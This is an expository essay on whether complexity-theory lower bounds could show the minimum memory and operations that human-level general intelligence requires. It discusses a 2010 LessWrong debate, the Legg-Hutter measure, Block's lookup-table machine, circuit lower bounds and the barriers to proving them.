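# The minimum computing resources for general intelligence, and what complexity lower bounds would show

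## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much computing a task takes, measured in steps and memory. For some tasks, researchers can prove that every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of yet, needs at least a certain amount. This minimum is called a lower bound. Nobody has proved one for general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to handle the whole range of problems that people handle. With a good lower bound, researchers could work out how small and slow a machine could be and still think as well as a person, and how much room there is to improve on the human brain.

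A sharp version of the question appears in a comment on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). The post criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for public claims that outsiders found hard to believe. The commenter suggested a more technical reason why mainstream AI researchers kept their distance. According to the comment, most people in the field already suspected that human-level intelligence requires X bits of memory and Y bit operations per second, with X and Y both close to the brain's figures. The institute hoped for a mathematical breakthrough, but the commenter expected any such breakthrough to be a disappointment, because it would confirm that suspicion.

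The commenter thought this would refute the idea of recursive self-improvement in software, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI software. Software could improve until it approached the theoretical optimum. Engineers could then build it directly into hardware for one more large gain, after which the process would end.

### The exchange

The commenter's main evidence was a hardware estimate that counted a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another, as one transistor, or ten at most. The brain then has about 10¹⁵ transistor equivalents, each running at about 10³ cycles per second, for a total of 10¹⁸ transistor cycles per second. A typical processor of the time had the same total, with about 10⁹ transistors running at 10⁹ cycles per second. By this estimate, the chip's only advantage was that its components were a million times faster than nerve cells, and the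 brain did far more with the same number of transistor cycles per second.

The multiplication is right, but the conclusion does not follow. The estimate compares the brain with an ordinary computer of about 2010. If that computer matched the brain's total and could not do what a brain does, its software was poor or it lacked something else, such as memory. The estimate does not show how far below the brain's total a better design could go. Both totals are upper bounds, since they assume that every synapse and every transistor is active on every cycle.

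Critics in the thread thought the claim was plainly wrong. One replied that computers had already overtaken the brain in memory and arithmetic, and that the rest would follow. Another compared the brain's wiring to a telephone network with a separate cable between any two people who might want to talk, and added that nobody can copy or back up the brain's contents. But the commenter had claimed that the brain is close to the minimum needed for the things it does well, and these defects, though real, have little bearing on that.

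The argument about evolution was more relevant. A critic held that evolution had to build the brain from parts that DNA can specify, for the environments in which animals happened to live, so we should be shocked if the brain were anywhere near optimal for general intelligence. The commenter answered that evolution had had plenty of time to find good cells, good signalling and then good circuits, and cited the first stage of the visual cortex, whose edge detectors compress visual input in a provably optimal way. That example is weaker than it sounds, because "optimal" there means optimal by some chosen measure of a good code for images, and it concerns one early stage of one sense. Plenty of time may not be enough either, because evolution makes small changes to animals that already work, and such a search can settle on a good design without reaching much better ones.

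The commenter also asked how long chips would have to keep improving, without anyone building a general AI, before people would accept that the brain is well optimised. The reply was that such a failure would show how hard a working design is to find, but very little about how good the brain's design is. This seems correct, because even a compact program can be extremely hard to discover.

When pressed for a number, one critic bet at even odds that the brain uses at least 10,000 times as many bits as the minimum needed to represent a human-equivalent mind. A commenter estimated that the brain holds 100 terabytes to 1 petabyte, so if the critic was right, such a mind could fit in 10 to 100 gigabytes. Neither derived a figure from anything like a proof, and the commenter conceded that nobody yet knew how close the brain was to the minimum.

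The same general view still has defenders on the forum. Much later, jacob_cannell, in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, judged the brain "reasonably close to pareto efficiency in intelligence per watt" among irreversible computers, the ordinary kind that erase information as they work. Pareto efficiency means that one measure can't improve without another getting worse. He still thought a massive advance was possible, mostly in raw speed.

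### The argument in four premises

The thread never sets the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction would be:

Premise 1: General intelligence is a task, or a family of tasks, that one can define precisely enough to prove theorems about.

Premise 2: Mathematicians can prove a substantial lower bound on the resources that this task requires.

Premise 3: The bound lies near the resources of the human brain.

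Premise 4: Where a system already works close to the lower bound, better software can gain little.

Conclusion: Improvements in software cannot make human-level intelligence much cheaper than it is in the brain.

Nearly all of the thread is about how far the brain is from the minimum. The commenter also touched on definition, saying that how much computing human-level vision takes is a concrete problem with a concrete answer. That is true once someone has defined human-level vision, because a minimum then exists even if nobody can find it. Proving a theorem about it requires a proof that covers every method, which may be out of reach even though the minimum exists.

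The human brain produces human-level intelligence, so the resources it uses are enough. In complexity theory, a demonstration of this kind, usually a working method, establishes an upper bound. The minimum for human-level intelligence therefore cannot be more than the brain uses, and the dispute is entirely about how far below that it lies. A lower bound would limit how far the resources needed for human-level performance could be reduced. It would not establish what a bigger or faster machine could do beyond that level, so it is a narrower conclusion than the commenter's claim about recursive self-improvement.

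The commenter also complained that the forum's members leaned on Bayesian probability theory, the rules for revising degrees of belief in the light of evidence. The commenter found this emphasis depressing when complexity theory was "the proper domain", and considered work such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run, more philosophical than practical. Bayesian theory describes what an ideal reasoner should conclude from the evidence, while complexity theory studies how many steps it takes to reach that conclusion. This complaint is independent of whether the brain is wasteful or close to optimal.

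### Which resources

"X bits of memory and Y operations per second" runs together several quantities that need separate treatment:

- Program length is the number of bits needed to write a system down, including everything it has stored. For a brain this covers whatever the synapses have retained from a lifetime of experience.
- Working memory is the space that a computation writes to and reads from while it runs. Complexity theorists call it space.
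- Operations are the elementary steps a computation takes. Engineers usually quote a rate, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers.
- Energy is what the hardware draws to carry out those steps, in joules.

The thread's X was mostly program length, since the petabyte figure measures what the synapses store. Its Y is a rate, and a rate makes sense as a minimum only with a deadline. A computation of 10¹⁸ steps needs 10¹⁸ operations per second if the answer is due in one second, but under 3 × 10¹⁴ if it is due in an hour. Two participants ran into this difficulty. One held that machines would need brain-level hardware, within an order of magnitude or so, to compete with human workers on cost. The other asked why a machine three times slower than a person should be competitive when one ten thousand times slower should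 not. The answer depends on wages and electricity prices, so a theorem about intelligence will not provide it.

A system can be near the minimum for one resource and far from it for another. For example, jacob_cannell argues that artificial neural networks should need far fewer stored numbers than the brain to do low-level sensing and movement equally well with the same amount of computing. This is because artificial networks can use the same stored number in many places, a technique called weight sharing, while biological networks can do little of this. He expects the advantage to shrink for language and factual knowledge, where there is less repetition to exploit. If he is right, a machine could use as many operations as the brain but have a much shorter program.

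Using a system also differs from producing it. A finished system needs operations and memory to act, while producing it takes operations, memory and data. The amounts can differ enormously. In a calculation that jacob_cannell quotes, Meta trained its language model Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 graphics processors, each of which can generate about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. If each copy of the model needs 40 tokens a second, the training cluster could run about 1.2 million copies at once. His objection was about working memory. If each copy needs a terabyte of its own, a thousand copies need a thousand terabytes, however many operations the processors can perform. A lower bound on the resources needed to produce a system would therefore not establish what the finished system needs to run, and a bound on operations would not establish how much memory is needed.

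### How a lower bound works

Sorting is the standard example because the proof is short and the answer complete. Consider a method that must put four different items in order and can only compare two items at a time to find which is larger. The items can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, and the method must distinguish all of them because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so four comparisons have at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of outcomes, and five have at most 32. With only four comparisons, at least two orderings would produce the same outcomes, so the method would rearrange them in the same way and get at least one wrong. Every method therefore needs at least five comparisons in the worst case, meaning on the hardest input of that size.

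This is only a lower bound, and showing that five comparisons are enough requires a method that never uses more. One such method sorts the items as two pairs, which takes two comparisons, and then merges the pairs by repeatedly comparing the smallest remaining item of each, which takes at most three more. This gives an upper bound of five, which equals the lower bound, so no method can do better in the worst case.

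For a million items, the same counting gives a minimum of about 18.5 million comparisons. Comparing every item with every other takes about 500 billion. The merging method needs at most about 19 million, so switching to it reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of roughly 26,000, and any further improvement can save only two or three per cent. The LessWrong commenter expected the same pattern for intelligence, with a large gain while the software is bad and then a hard limit.

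The lower bound on sorting by comparisons holds only under the stated rules. If the items are exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can put each one into a numbered pile and read the piles off in order, without comparing any two marks. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover programs that sort this way. The bound is also for the worst case. Four items that arrive in the right order need only three comparisons to confirm it, and a method that checks for this first will do well wherever most lists arrive nearly sorted. Anyone who wants a lower bound for intelligence has to state which operations the machine may use, and whether it must handle every possible input or only the kinds that occur in the world.

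### Some terms from complexity theory

Most problems have no known proof as tidy as the one for sorting, so complexity theorists group problems by how fast the computing resources they require grow with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Problems in P are considered tractable, at least in principle.

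Other problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. One example is deciding whether any selection from a hundred large whole numbers adds up to exactly a given total. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its numbers. Trying every selection means about 10³⁰ attempts, which would take some 40,000 years at the thread's 10¹⁸ steps per second. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast general method for it would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

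NP-hardness concerns how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, not how many operations a problem of a given size needs. A better method for the same puzzle splits the hundred numbers into two halves, lists the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sums of each half, sorts the lists and looks for a pair that makes the total. At the same speed this takes about a tenth of a second, but in its simplest form the method needs enough working memory to store those 10¹⁵ sums. With two hundred numbers, it is back to about 10³⁰ steps.

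Classes of this kind also ignore constant factors, so two methods belong to the same class even if one takes ten thousand times as many steps as the other on every input. This matters for the 2010 dispute because the commenter spoke of software approaching the optimum complexity class. Even if someone proved that the brain's way of learning belongs to the best possible class, the critic who bet on four orders of magnitude could still be right.

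Circuits are often the better tool for questions about definite amounts. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that computes a function on inputs of one size, and its size is the number of gates. The size of the smallest circuit that does a job is a specific number, constant factors included. The commenter had something like this in mind when claiming that the brain is efficient "at the circuit level". But a brain reuses its wiring, so a count of its parts has to be multiplied by the number of steps it takes before it can be compared with a count of gates.

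Program length has its own theory, which defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The same definition applies to behaviour, so the commenter who asked about the fewest bits that could represent a human-equivalent mind was asking about Kolmogorov complexity. Upper bounds are easy in principle, since any program that does the job provides one, but lower bounds are much harder because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every string.

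One argument from the thread also fails under this definition. The critic who bet on four orders of magnitude defended the bet by noting that each of the brain's hundred billion neurons, and each of about as many supporting cells, carries a full copy of the DNA. But a program can store the DNA once and add an instruction to repeat it, and writing down the number one hundred billion takes 37 bits. Another participant similarly objected that if every cell took its instructions from a central server holding a single copy, nobody would count that copy again for each cell. The bet may still be good, but the argument for it needs to be based on what the synapses store.

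## What counts as general intelligence when it is treated as a computing problem

The argument that the minimum is close to the brain's computing resources assumes that we can define general intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it. For any task, the size of a lower bound depends on which inputs the machine has to handle, what counts as success, how much time it has to reply and how large the inputs can get. These choices make a large difference, for example, in the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

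Splitting a set of a hundred large numbers into two halves gives the answer in about 10¹⁷ steps. If every number is below 1,000, no total can exceed 100,000, so a program can go through the numbers one by one, keep a list of the totals reachable so far, and finish in about 10 million steps. If a total within one per cent of the target is good enough, the program can drop totals that are nearly the same as others on the list and finish in a few hundred million steps, even with large numbers. With only twenty numbers, it can try all of the roughly one million selections. The deadline determines which methods can be used. Trying every selection from a hundred numbers uses almost no memory but is far too slow, while the halves method can meet a deadline of one second but in its simplest form needs a great deal of memory.

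Defining intelligence requires the same choices, and there is no obvious way to make them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It suggests defining superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition includes a year because better tools make people more capable, and without that limit the experts could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. These definitions are good enough for discussing how AI might develop, but a proof would need exact numbers in place of "most" and "perhaps". The bar can also be much lower. A theorem about learning by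 Iris van Rooij and colleagues requires only that a machine's behaviour match a person's somewhat more often than random guessing would.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known exact definition dates from 2007, when the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to score an agent by its performance across every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. In symbols:

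Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of what the agent has observed and done.
- μ is an environment, which supplies the agent's observations and rewards. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
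- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.
- Υ(π), with a capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

E determines which tasks count and V defines success, but the formula has no deadline and no penalty for computation. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a thousand operations for each action and the other needs 10¹⁰⁰. The highest-scoring agent, AIXI, is uncomputable. The measure alone therefore implies no minimum computing resources. Finding a minimum requires choosing a score and asking what resources are enough to reach it.

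Picking the score is also awkward because no general procedure computes K, so nobody can calculate a person's exact score. The weights also fall very fast as the programs get longer. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and an ordinary job presumably takes a far longer program, so doing any one job well hardly affects the score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of "current and future human interest", but they add that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

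### Generality relative to a budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January, builds the missing resource limits into the definition. Its central quantity is the generality functional:

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the agent and τ is a task, which consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. Π(τ, A; B) is how well the agent does at the task within the budget B, which limits its operations, memory, training examples, elapsed time and use of outside tools. μ is now a probability distribution over tasks instead of a single environment, and E_{τ∼μ} is the average over tasks drawn from it. Because an average can hide many failures, a stricter version uses the highest score that the agent reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks.

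Majumdar rejects worst-case scoring because a single task designed to defeat the agent would determine its score. That is reasonable in a definition of generality, but it makes lower bounds harder to prove. A machine that reaches a given score on every task also reaches it on average, so proving that a machine needs certain resources to reach that average is a stronger result than proving that it needs them to reach that score on every task.

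Under this definition, an agent can be called general only for a specified distribution of tasks. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and puts all the probability first on one and then on the other. This is valid, but it shows little about the distributions that people would choose, and nearly every machine might get the same result on two sensible samples of human work. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy generality. But the proof works by mixing in tasks that the agent fails, and their share has to exceed the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, the change has to be larger than 5 per cent, which is not arbitrarily small.

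The same paper also criticizes the term "human-level" because people differ and the term has no standard list of tasks or budget. Researchers could meet this objection more easily, by fixing a sample of people, a set of tasks and the tools allowed. These choices would be somewhat arbitrary, but a theorem only requires them to be exact.

The functional lets us state the 2010 question mathematically: for a fixed distribution, scoring and target score θ, which budgets allow some agent to reach θ? The answer is a region of budgets, and its edge shows how far one resource can replace another.

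### The look-up table

The most extreme replacement is a table. For any task of bounded length, a machine can store the right reply to every possible input and look it up.

Suppose a judge questions the machine for an hour at 120 words a minute, and each word carries about five bits of information. The machine then receives 10 bits a second, or 36,000 bits in the hour, so there are up to 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10¹⁰⁸³⁷. The table needs a row for each input, plus rows for the moments partway through when a reply is due, which at most double the total. It does not need to list the machine's side of the conversation, because the judge's words and the table together determine it.

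Using the table takes little time or working memory. If the rows form a tree in which each bit of input selects the left or right branch, the machine takes 36,000 steps in the hour, or ten a second, plus the steps needed to print the replies. Its working memory only has to record the current position in the tree, which takes 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. But the program is extremely long, because it includes the table.

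The LessWrong commenter put the brain at 10¹⁸ transistor cycles per second. No theorem that counts only operations can establish a minimum anywhere near that for an hour of conversation, because the table can produce the conversation with very few operations, if following a branch counts as one step however far away the next row is. The same argument applies to the Legg-Hutter measure. Total reward is at most 1, so whatever a near-optimal agent earns after some late enough step adds almost nothing to its score. If only finitely many observations and actions are possible at each step, a finite table of that agent's actions up to then scores almost as high. Nobody could compute such a table, but it exists, so even a score close to AIXI's does not imply a large minimum number of operations.

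Majumdar has an axiom intended to exclude solutions of this kind. It requires an agent that can do each of two tasks to be able to do them in combination, on a budget that grows no faster than, for example, a fixed power of the original. But the table satisfies this axiom, because doubling the length of a conversation only squares the number of rows. A modest limit on memory from the start excludes the table.

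### Whether size and speed belong in the definition

Philosophers took up the table as a problem for the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who record every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds the recorded conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

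Block considered the objection that the number of possible conversations makes such a machine impossible. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. This is far below 10¹⁰⁸³⁷ because his conversation is slower and has fewer bits per word, but it still exceeds the number of particles in the universe. He replied that an argument about the concept of intelligence needs only a logically possible example. He added that the machine might also be physically possible, because if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, the recordings could perhaps fit into a space the size of a human head.

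The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore proposed to count a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without such an explosion. Block answered that this condition is about what happens inside the machine, which concedes his main point. He also found it ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also work only on problems that are short enough. So Block kept size and speed out of the definition. He thought the machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted he could say little about what that was.

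The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, restored a limit on size by requiring that storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's machine fails this condition, although its search stays manageable. Block had called such conditions ad hoc, but Shieber replied that this one is an exact way of requiring that the machine has not memorised its answers. He also argued that a judge can test for it from outside by sampling conversations. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have about one chance in 10²⁷ of handling 750 out of 1,000 random ones. To handle half of them from memory, it would need a table about as large as one that covered them all. Even with 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, a generous figure for the whole universe, a table could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, which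 is around 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Shieber argued that infinitely divisible matter would not help, because current physics limits how much information a region of space can hold.

Shieber (2014) refined the estimate in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*. At 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second, the limit on the test's length is about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large memory lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, regardless of the age of the universe. Errors in the physics would make little difference, because the length of the test grows only with the logarithm of the storage. By the 2007 calculation, 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would be enough for a test of about 800 words.

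This shows that the table is physically impossible, provided that judges draw from a wide enough range of questions. Shieber claimed only that the argument defeats Block's objection to the Turing test, not that it makes the test sufficient for intelligence. The argument also falls well short of a lower bound for conversation, because it rules out only the table and no more compact method.

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the AI researcher Hector Levesque used size against a different thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a rule book, and so appears to understand Chinese without understanding it. Levesque replaced this with a room that only has to do sums. If each question is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible questions, so no book could list the answers. Any book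 that fits in the room has to contain a method of adding. Levesque concluded that even behaviour this simple requires the appropriate mental qualities. His argument uses size as evidence about what goes on in the room, and does not need to make it part of the definition of intelligence. This seems to be good evidence that the room contains a method, but weaker evidence of mental qualities, since a pocket calculator also contains a method of adding.

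In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson treated the table of stored answers as a reason to argue about resources. People decide that someone else is conscious after a limited exchange, which he generously put at 10²⁰ bits. A table covering every exchange of that length is finite, so a computer could in principle pass the same test. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from theorems about what no computer can ever do, but because such a table is possible, those theorems cannot settle whether a computer could pass. Penrose replied that a computer full of stored answers would not really be deciding which statements are true. Aaronson noted that this reply gives up the idea of a test that people can pass and computers cannot.

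Aaronson thought that Penrose could have made a coherent claim by turning to complexity and arguing that every program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so that no program does much better than the table. This would be an enormous lower bound on the resources needed for conversation, since it implies that no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for the claim, and saw little hope of a proof even if it is true, because mathematicians cannot yet prove much simpler statements of the same kind. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him a variant in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. That would be a lower bound on the resources needed for learning, while running the program would still take few resources.

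There is fairly strong evidence against Aaronson's speculation. If the brain is an ordinary physical computer, then about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses are enough for a lifetime of conversation. Language models are also evidence against it. Llama 3 70B stores 70 billion numbers, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and can reply sensibly to inputs many times longer than the 670 bits at which any lookup table becomes infeasible. Aaronson took no position on whether size and speed belong in the definition of intelligence. He needed them only to ask whether a machine could pass the Turing test.

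### Fixing memory, time and ability together

A lower bound does not depend on who is right about what "intelligent" means. Even if Block is right that the table behaves well without being intelligent, the table still shows that this behaviour needs few operations. Only a limit on memory rules out the table, and that limit has to include program length because the table's working memory is tiny.

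Limiting memory alone has the opposite problem, because it allows programs that are small but far too slow to use. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Block described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the body. Its storage would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and the same equations would work for an hour or a decade, but it would need an immense number of operations. A proof that conversation requires a certain program length, with no limit on time, would have to cover machines like these, so that minimum could be far below what any usable system needs.

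A definition of general intelligence also has to set a level of ability. Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, one version of which took about 200 lines of code, picked out key words such as "father" and replied with stock phrases, and it briefly fooled some people. Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small store of conversations and some similar tricks might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored and stop paying attention. It would be much harder to match an attentive expert this way.

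A useful lower bound would therefore have roughly this form: for tasks from a stated distribution, with replies due by a stated time, every system that reaches score θ either has a program of at least P bits or uses at least T operations per reply. Many such pairs of P and T would form a curve. The X and Y of the 2010 comment describe a single point. Even if the brain lies close to the curve at that point, a machine with much more storage might do the same work with far fewer operations.

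## What can be proved about the number of operations

Any lower bound on T requires a proof that no method can use fewer operations. The easiest proofs start from the fact that a system must read whatever its answer depends on.

### Reading the input

An input bit is essential if changing that bit alone can change the right answer. A circuit that ignored an essential bit would sometimes be wrong, so every essential bit needs a path to the output. Gates that do not lead to the output can be removed without changing the answer. If s gates remain, connecting them and the N essential bits into one network takes at least N + s − 1 wires. Each gate accepts at most two wires, so there are at most 2s wires, and s must be at least N − 1 however the gates share their results. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) improve on this elementary bound in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*.

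Suppose a camera delivers a million pixel values ten times a second. If the right response can depend on every value, and each operation combines two numbers, the system needs at least 999,999 operations per image, or about 10⁷ per second. This bound stays the same even if today's response depends on everything the camera recorded last year, because the proof only requires each value to enter the calculation once.

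The 10⁷ figure applies only to tasks where any single pixel might change the correct response and the system must never miss one that does. A program that only has to tell whether a room is light or dark can sample a few hundred pixels and nearly always be right.

### The counting argument

In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that most functions need far more gates than this. His argument compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits.

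A yes-or-no function of n bits is a table with 2ⁿ rows and an answer of 0 or 1 in each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For n = 100, the exponent 2ⁿ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A circuit with s gates can be described by listing each gate's type, of which there are 16, and where its two input wires come from, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s such circuits. When s is around 10²⁸, each gate takes about 189 bits to describe, which allows at most about 2^(189s) circuits. To compute every function, s must therefore be at least about 7 × 10²⁷. Circuits with 6 × 10²⁷ gates can compute such a tiny fraction of the functions that one picked at random is practically certain to need more gates. A more careful count shows that most functions need at least about 2ⁿ/n gates.

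There are more functions than small circuits, so some functions must need large circuits, but this argument doesn't identify any of them. Someone could define "the first function, in some fixed order, that needs 10²⁷ gates", but finding out which function that is would take an impractically long search. Complexity theorists therefore look for an explicit function that needs large circuits, where "explicit" usually means in P or NP.

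We can also learn little about intelligence from the count, because most of these functions are patternless tables, like the record of 2ⁿ coin tosses, and a function that recognises faces is not one chosen at random.

### The best bounds for explicit functions

For explicit functions, the proved minimums are small multiples of n. They come mostly from a method called gate elimination, which is easiest to follow for parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If one input bit is fixed at 0 or 1, a gate that reads it has only one input that can still vary, so that gate can be removed. The rest of the circuit still computes the parity of the remaining bits, or the opposite answer. Repeating this until only one bit is free takes n − 1 steps, and each step removes at least one gate, so the original circuit had at least n − 1 gates.

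That is no better than the bound from reading the input. To prove a bound of 3n, a researcher needs a function that still varies after almost n restrictions, and a proof that some restriction always removes three gates from any circuit for that function. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, used affine dispersers, which are functions that do not become constant even when many equations such as "bit 1 plus bit 3 plus bit 7 is odd" restrict the input. With a long case analysis, they raised the record to about 3.1n gates. The record was 2n in 1965, 2.5n in 1977 and 3n in 1984, and nobody improved on 3n for over thirty years.

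The record has since risen again. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, credit Mishra and Santhanam with a bound of 3.5n for a function in P, and Yianni and Allahyar credit the same pair with about 4n. Yianni and Allahyar also prove a bound for 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause of a formula whose clauses each offer three alternatives. With their way of writing the formulas as bits, the bound is at least about 17/7 gates per input bit, or 2.43.

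Gate elimination may not go much further. Li and Yang thought it hopeless for proving a bound that grows faster than linearly in n, because it uses only small neighbourhoods of gates. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman note in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) that one formal version of the method cannot prove a lower bound above 5n, though some gate-elimination arguments fall outside that version.

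A different kind of proof may have passed this limit. In November 2026, OpenAI published a paper by one of its models on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), outside researchers noticed that the proof relied on a new circuit bound for the different problem of checking whether all the items in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, and adds that nobody has fully verified it. If correct, it is a major theorem, because every earlier bound for comparable problems in general circuits was a fixed multiple of n.

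However, it would hardly change the camera example. At eight bits per pixel, an image has 8 million bits. If the task were as hard as Mishra and Santhanam's function, a bound of 4n would give 32 million gates per image, or about 3 × 10⁸ gate operations per second. The brain is often said to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is about three million times as many, and a single floating-point operation takes many gates. For an image of this size, log n is about 23, so even the new bound with a = 1 and no small constant in front would leave a gap of more than 10⁵. Nobody has shown that vision is as hard as these specially chosen functions, and the only bound proved for vision is the number of operations needed to read the input.

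A lower bound would have to be about 10¹⁴ operations per image, slightly more than n², to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second. The theorem the LessWrong commenter expects is therefore far stronger than any lower bound anyone has proved for a natural task in general circuits.

The number of gates a circuit needs also grows with the amount of stored data, even when the task is to fetch a single bit. An ordinary computer can fetch one of N stored bits in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. Carmosino and colleagues prove that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 2N + log N − 2 gates for the same task, because it must have a path from every stored bit to the output. Looking up a reply in a stored table therefore takes few steps on an ordinary computer but an extremely large number of gates in a circuit.

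### Predicting other programs

Much larger bounds can be proved for a single program that must handle inputs of every size. Suppose a program could predict, in only n² steps, what any other program will answer after n³ steps. One could then write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist. This argument, called diagonalisation, shows that no general method can predict every program's answer much faster than by running the program.

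This comes closer than the circuit bounds to a theorem about general intelligence, since an agent that had to succeed in every computable environment would face such programs. But people without pencil and paper cannot predict arbitrary programs beyond a few dozen steps. A definition of general intelligence based on what people can do would therefore exclude the task, and the bound would not apply.

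### Why stronger proofs are hard to find

Researchers have identified three barriers to proving that P differs from NP. Each shows that a whole family of arguments cannot succeed.

Relativization concerns proofs that don't examine how machines work inside, such as proofs by diagonalization. Suppose every machine has an oracle, a device that answers any question of a chosen kind in one step. The argument about predicting programs still works, because the critic's program can use the oracle too. But in 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. An argument that works with every oracle would give the same answer for both, so it cannot settle whether P equals NP.

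The natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found in 1994, concerns circuits. It works as follows:

1. To prove that a function needs a large circuit, a researcher looks for a property that this function has and that no function with a small circuit has.
2. In most known proofs, a random function also has the property with reasonable probability. And a computer that is given the function's whole table of 2ⁿ answers can check for the property in a time no longer than a fixed power of 2ⁿ.
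3. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist. These have small circuits, but without a secret key nobody can tell their answers from coin tosses in any feasible amount of time.
4. The property would tell them apart. Random functions often have it, and pseudorandom functions never do, because their circuits are small.

So if there are pseudorandom functions that can resist tests that run as long as the one in step 2, no proof of this kind can show that the number of gates a function needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ partly because they believe secure cryptography exists, but secure cryptography would rule out the most obvious way of proving that they differ.

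Fan, Li and Yang (2021) showed in *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and Tight Barriers to Lower Bound Proofs* that if pseudorandom functions exist at all, some of them can be computed with about 2n gates. In that case, a proof cannot establish even a 3n bound using a property that a fast test could detect from a sample of a function's answers. Li and Yang's 3.1n proof avoids this barrier because it relies on a function remaining variable under so many different restrictions that no small sample can show it.

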